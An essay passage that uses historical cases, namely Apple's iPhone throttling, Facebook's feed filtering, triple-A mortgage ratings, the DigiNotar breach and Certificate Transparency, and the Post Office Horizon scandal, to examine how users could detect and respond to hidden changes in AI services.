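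Users uploaded between 400,000 and 1.1 million results a month to Poole's company, giving it a collection of scores that no single phone owner could match. Poole sorted the iPhone 6s scores by the version of Apple's operating system on the phone. MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) reports that nearly all the phones on version 10.2 scored about the same, while on version 10.2.1, which Apple had released that January, smaller groups of phones also clustered at several lower scores. OSnews quotes Poole as saying that he had left out phones in low-power mode, which would have been an innocent reason for low scores.

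The separate peaks revealed more than an average would have. If one phone in ten runs at 60% of its normal speed, the average drops by only 4%, which could have many causes, but a chart of individual scores has a second peak at 60%. That peak suggests that software has set a limit, because ordinary wear would have spread the scores out.

Poole published his charts on 18 December, and Apple confirmed the practice two days later. Apple explained, in a statement quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone* (Gray, 2017), that old, cold or nearly empty batteries are less able to supply the current a phone needs at its busiest moments. It had limited the processor in such phones to stop them from shutting down suddenly. The slowdown could be large. In an informal test, iFixit, which sells repair parts and guides, found four older iPhones that scored as low as 40% of the published figure.

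The same method could work for some faults in AI services. If thousands of users ran the same 20 questions, those whose requests went to a faulty server might get scores around 40% while the rest got around 80%, and a chart of the scores would have two peaks. But a chatbot's score varies by chance, whereas Geekbench runs the same calculations every time. With 20 questions, scores typically vary by about nine percentage points, so a group at 70% would blend into a group at 80%. Poole also had a record from before the change, because volunteers had uploaded their scores for their own reasons over many months.

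iPhone owners had another advantage in that they could replace the battery and see whether the phone sped up. A ChatGPT subscriber did something similar in 2026 by logging into a friend's account on the same device and getting the Pro model back. Most users of an AI service have no part they can swap.

People had suspected for years that Apple slowed old phones to sell new ones, and its admission seemed to prove them right. Apple said the slowdown kept phones with worn batteries from switching themselves off, and a slow phone is arguably better than one that shuts down. But an owner who doesn't know the cause may spend hundreds of dollars on a new phone when a new battery would have fixed the old one. Apple apologised on 28 December 2017 and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. In March 2018 it added a screen that shows the battery's condition and lets owners turn the slowdown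 off.

In February 2020, the French consumer authority announced a €25 million fine against Apple for not telling customers that it had slowed some iPhones. That year Apple also agreed to pay $113 million to a group of American states and up to $500 million to iPhone owners. Most customers evidently stayed with Apple. In January 2019 its chief executive, Tim Cook, said discounted battery replacements were one reason people were buying fewer new iPhones, which suggests that many had kept the phones Apple had slowed.

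### The posts Facebook left out

Facebook's news feed has never had room for everything a person's friends post, so software chooses what to show. The company had discussed this publicly for years, but many users still didn't know. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*, a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, found that 25 of them did not know that software was filtering their feeds.

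The researchers built a tool that showed each person their filtered Facebook feed beside the full list of their friends' posts. People who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and often angry, especially when it had hidden posts from close friends or family. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and, not thinking to blame Facebook, assumed the friend had chosen to leave them out, so the filter had affected how they saw their friendships.

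By the end of the study the anger had faded, and most participants were satisfied with what the filter had chosen. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the feed as before they learned of the filter. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. This is good evidence that discovering a hidden filter needn't destroy trust, though 40 volunteers can't represent all of Facebook's users, and the researchers had given them an unusually clear explanation.

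In June 2014, a Facebook experiment caused a public scandal. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, by Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, described a test on 689,003 users during one week in January 2012. Facebook withheld a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote, a difference that neither they nor their friends could have noticed.

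*PNAS* later published an expression of concern that Facebook's experiment may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the rules that bind universities. It announced a stricter internal review of its research in October 2014. Facebook reported 1.32 billion monthly users in June 2014 and 1.49 billion a year later. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023 and for the rest in February 2024.

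People who left Facebook had to give up contact with friends who stayed, a loss that people who change chatbots don't face. Omissions are also harder for outsiders to expose in a chatbot's answers than in a Facebook feed. Eslami and colleagues could show people the missing posts because their friends had written them. When training or a system prompt makes a chatbot leave out a treatment for a bad knee, the omitted sentence was never written, so researchers can only compare the answer with what another model or a doctor would have included.

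### Top grades for bad mortgages

Before 2008, most investors in mortgage securities relied on credit ratings much as a chatbot's user relies on a model's name. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Investors in the top layer were paid first, so they lost nothing until defaults had used up the layers beneath it. Hardly any investors could examine the loans one by one. The banks paid agencies such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

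The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that grade in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission also found that until late 2006, Moody's had no model designed for the combined risks of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 securities backed by such loans.

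Much of the error came from how the agencies estimated the chance that many borrowers would default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in a thousand. But if there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump in which 40% of borrowers default, and fewer than 7% default in ordinary times, the top layer loses money about one time in ten. The average default rate is 10% in both cases. Data from years of rising house prices would not show the difference.

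An average accuracy score for an AI model can mislead in the same way. If the model's mistakes are independent, a hospital that uses it for 1,000 summaries can expect occasional bad ones. But if a hidden change affects every summary that mentions a particular drug, the errors are concentrated in those summaries, and checking them with a second service built on the same model gives little protection.

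Trust in the securities collapsed suddenly once borrowers began to default. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds, saying it could no longer value some assets fairly "regardless of their quality or credit rating". Sound securities had become as hard to sell as bad ones, much as Akerlof's lemons model predicts for used cars. In 2008 private companies issued almost no new mortgage securities in the United States.

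The rating agencies survived because investors still needed someone to grade bonds and many financial regulations required a rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told American regulators to remove those requirements and created an office to supervise the agencies. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. But the issuer still usually pays for the rating. An AI provider that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, even with proof that the evaluator tested the right model.

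Investors eventually discover a bad mortgage rating because borrowers stop paying and the investors lose money. Many bad chatbot answers never lead to such an event, so users may never discover a similar hidden weakness in an AI service as suddenly as investors did in 2007.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate. It is signed by a company the browser trusts, called a certificate authority, and confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. In 2011 hundreds of organisations could issue certificates, and almost any of them could issue one for any website. An intruder who controlled one authority could therefore impersonate Google or a bank, and the browser would show its usual padlock.

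In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites, and in July created forged ones. The Dutch security company Fox-IT identified 531 forgeries and couldn't rule out others. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the forgeries it found, but it missed one for Google and told neither the public nor the browser makers. In late August a man in Iran posted on a Google forum that the Chrome browser was warning him about Gmail. Chrome detected the forgery because Google had built in a list of the keys its own sites should use, but other browsers accepted it. Fox-IT found that the forged Google certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, where someone was probably reading people's email.

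Within days the main browser makers released updates that rejected DigiNotar's certificates. At first some still accepted the certificates DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because officials believed this part of the business was safe. The government withdrew its assurance on 3 September, after Fox-IT's early findings, and took control of the company's operations. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, little more than three weeks after the forum post. Most of the certificates it had issued were probably genuine, but none could be trusted because nobody could be sure which ones were.

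*Certificate Transparency* (2013), a technical specification by Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, describes a repair that requires certificate authorities to publish the certificates they issue.

1. The authority submits a certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to add it within a fixed time, usually a day.
2. The website shows these promises to the browser along with the certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without them.
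3. Website owners, or services working for them, watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

A log must not be able to delete or alter an entry unnoticed. It therefore computes a hash of each certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The log signs this final hash, which would change if anyone altered a single entry. To prove that a certificate is included, the log needs to supply only one neighbouring hash from each level. A log with a billion entries has about 30 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof is less than a kilobyte. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

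In September 2015, Google discovered from public certificate logs that Symantec, a large American security company, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec had issued it during a test, and first reported 23 such unauthorised test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs. Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered web addresses. Chrome began requiring public logging for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in stages that year.

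Certificate Transparency makes a false certificate much harder to keep secret, and it doesn't depend on the honesty of the authority that issued it. It does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if someone is watching the logs. A dishonest log could also show different versions to different people, so observers have to compare the final hashes they receive.

Combined with attestation, a public log of AI system versions would make it hard for a provider to secretly give one customer a different model. But its entries would be harder to interpret than those in a certificate log. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognise a false one immediately. Nobody outside an AI provider knows what the next version of a chatbot should contain, so someone would have to test each version. A provider that changes its prompts and filters every day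 could add entries faster than anyone could test them.

### Horizon and the people nobody believed

In 2000 the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to use it. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) notes that the software had no function for disputing a figure. Subpostmasters could call a helpline, but the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts.

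Subpostmasters using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software had a much clearer signal than most chatbot users, because they could count the cash in the drawer and see that the total on the screen was higher. In 2001 the Royal Mail's own engineers visited a branch and saw "phantom" transactions appear that nobody had entered, yet Fujitsu blamed operator error. The subpostmasters had no way to prove that the missing money had never existed. Many later told the public inquiry that the helpline had led them to believe nobody else was having the same trouble.

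In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that a problem with Horizon "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". A 2010 note describes a bug affecting about 40 branches, none of which had heard about it. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office considered three ways to deal with it. Fujitsu could change the branches' figures directly, which raised questions of tampering. The Post Office could correct the accounts through its normal process, but that might reveal that Horizon could lose data. It could also leave the accounts alone and write off the loss, but then some subpostmasters would not receive money they were due. According to the note, wide knowledge of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and help branches that were disputing its figures in court.

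Fujitsu could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, and a transaction it inserted could look like the subpostmaster's own work. Similarly, nothing in a model's answer shows whether a steering vector altered it. Fujitsu held a record of every key a subpostmaster had pressed, but the Post Office had to request it and often used less reliable management data instead. In the dispute over GPT-5.6 Pro, the provider also holds the records that could settle the matter, while users see only fragments.

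The Post Office also used its successes in court as evidence that the software worked. In an internal report of August 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, argued that the record of prosecutions supported the view that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound, even though those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's figures. He advised against an independent review partly because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and any sign that the company doubted Horizon would halt its prosecutions. Since 2000, English courts had also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

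More than 550 subpostmasters sued together. The High Court's judgment of December 2019, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), rejects a statistical argument that parties could easily make again in disputes about AI. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times in the system's history. He counted about three million branch-months (13,650 branches over some 18 years) and raised this to eight million because the claimants' branches were smaller than average. The chance that the bug had affected a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was then 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million. He calculated that Horizon would need 50,000 such bugs to raise the chance to one in ten.

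Mr Justice Fraser called Worden's method "wholly flawed". Bugs don't occur at random, since one appeared to affect only branches that served outlying places and another only foreign-currency sales. The claimants weren't a random sample either, as they had sued because their accounts had gone wrong. Worden had also relied on Horizon's good record, which was itself in dispute.

The calculation also leaves out how likely a bug is compared with other causes, such as theft or a mistake, which is what matters once a subpostmaster has an unexplained shortfall. If bugs and thefts each produce two such shortfalls per million branch-months, a bug is extremely unlikely to cause one at a given branch in a given month, but when a shortfall does occur, a bug is as likely as theft to be the cause.

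For an AI service, the same reasoning can favour the provider. In early August 2025 Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a normal answer is wrong 20% of the time and a misrouted one 60%, the chance that a given wrong answer was misrouted is only about 2%, because ordinary mistakes are far more common. A provider can therefore reasonably cite a low overall rate when a user has simply had a bad answer, but that rate is weak evidence against a user who reports a rare and specific symptom.

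Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had caused lasting errors. He described the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, as "not remotely robust". The system never alerted subpostmasters to any of these faults. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a report on one blogger's criticisms, and a senior manager ordered an urgent review. Later that day he told colleagues to "stand down". That month the board approved a strategy paper that described the company's computer systems as not fit for purpose, while its solicitors were still telling the claimants that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause.

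In April 2021 the Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 convictions, some more than 15 years old, and rejected three other appeals. Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* reports that the court found the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible. Public pressure grew much stronger after a television drama in January 2024, and that May Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions at once. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports the inquiry's findings that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves as a result.

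By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an investigation into software that Post Office branches used before Horizon. The police were waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

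### Who could withdraw trust

How quickly trust collapsed in these cases probably depended on who could withdraw it and what they would lose by doing so. The seriousness of the deception doesn't explain it, and neither does the company's honesty once people began asking questions. Comcast gave false answers and kept its customers, while DigiNotar stayed silent and went bankrupt.

A few browser makers could withdraw trust in DigiNotar's certificates for everyone with a software update, and the company's customers could buy new ones elsewhere. Facebook's users each had to decide alone whether to leave, and those who left would have lost touch with their friends. Subpostmasters had good reason to distrust the Post Office's Horizon system but had to keep using it. Managers and courts could have stopped relying on it, but they had little reason of their own to doubt it.

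Unlike a subpostmaster, someone who pays for a chatbot can usually switch to a competitor in minutes. But AI has no equivalent of the browser makers, because no organisation can both check an AI provider and cut it off for everyone. Cloud companies and large employers come closest, since they choose which models millions of people can use, though some also own shares in the providers or sell the providers' models.

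Horizon is a closer parallel when an AI system affects someone who is not its customer. If an employer uses a model to summarise complaints about its staff, or a benefits office uses one to look for fraud, an employee or claimant may know that the output is wrong but be unable to switch services or see the logs. That person would need more than better detection, as did the subpostmasters, who had already detected Horizon's errors. The subpostmasters needed access to the records and a rule that made the Post Office prove its figures.
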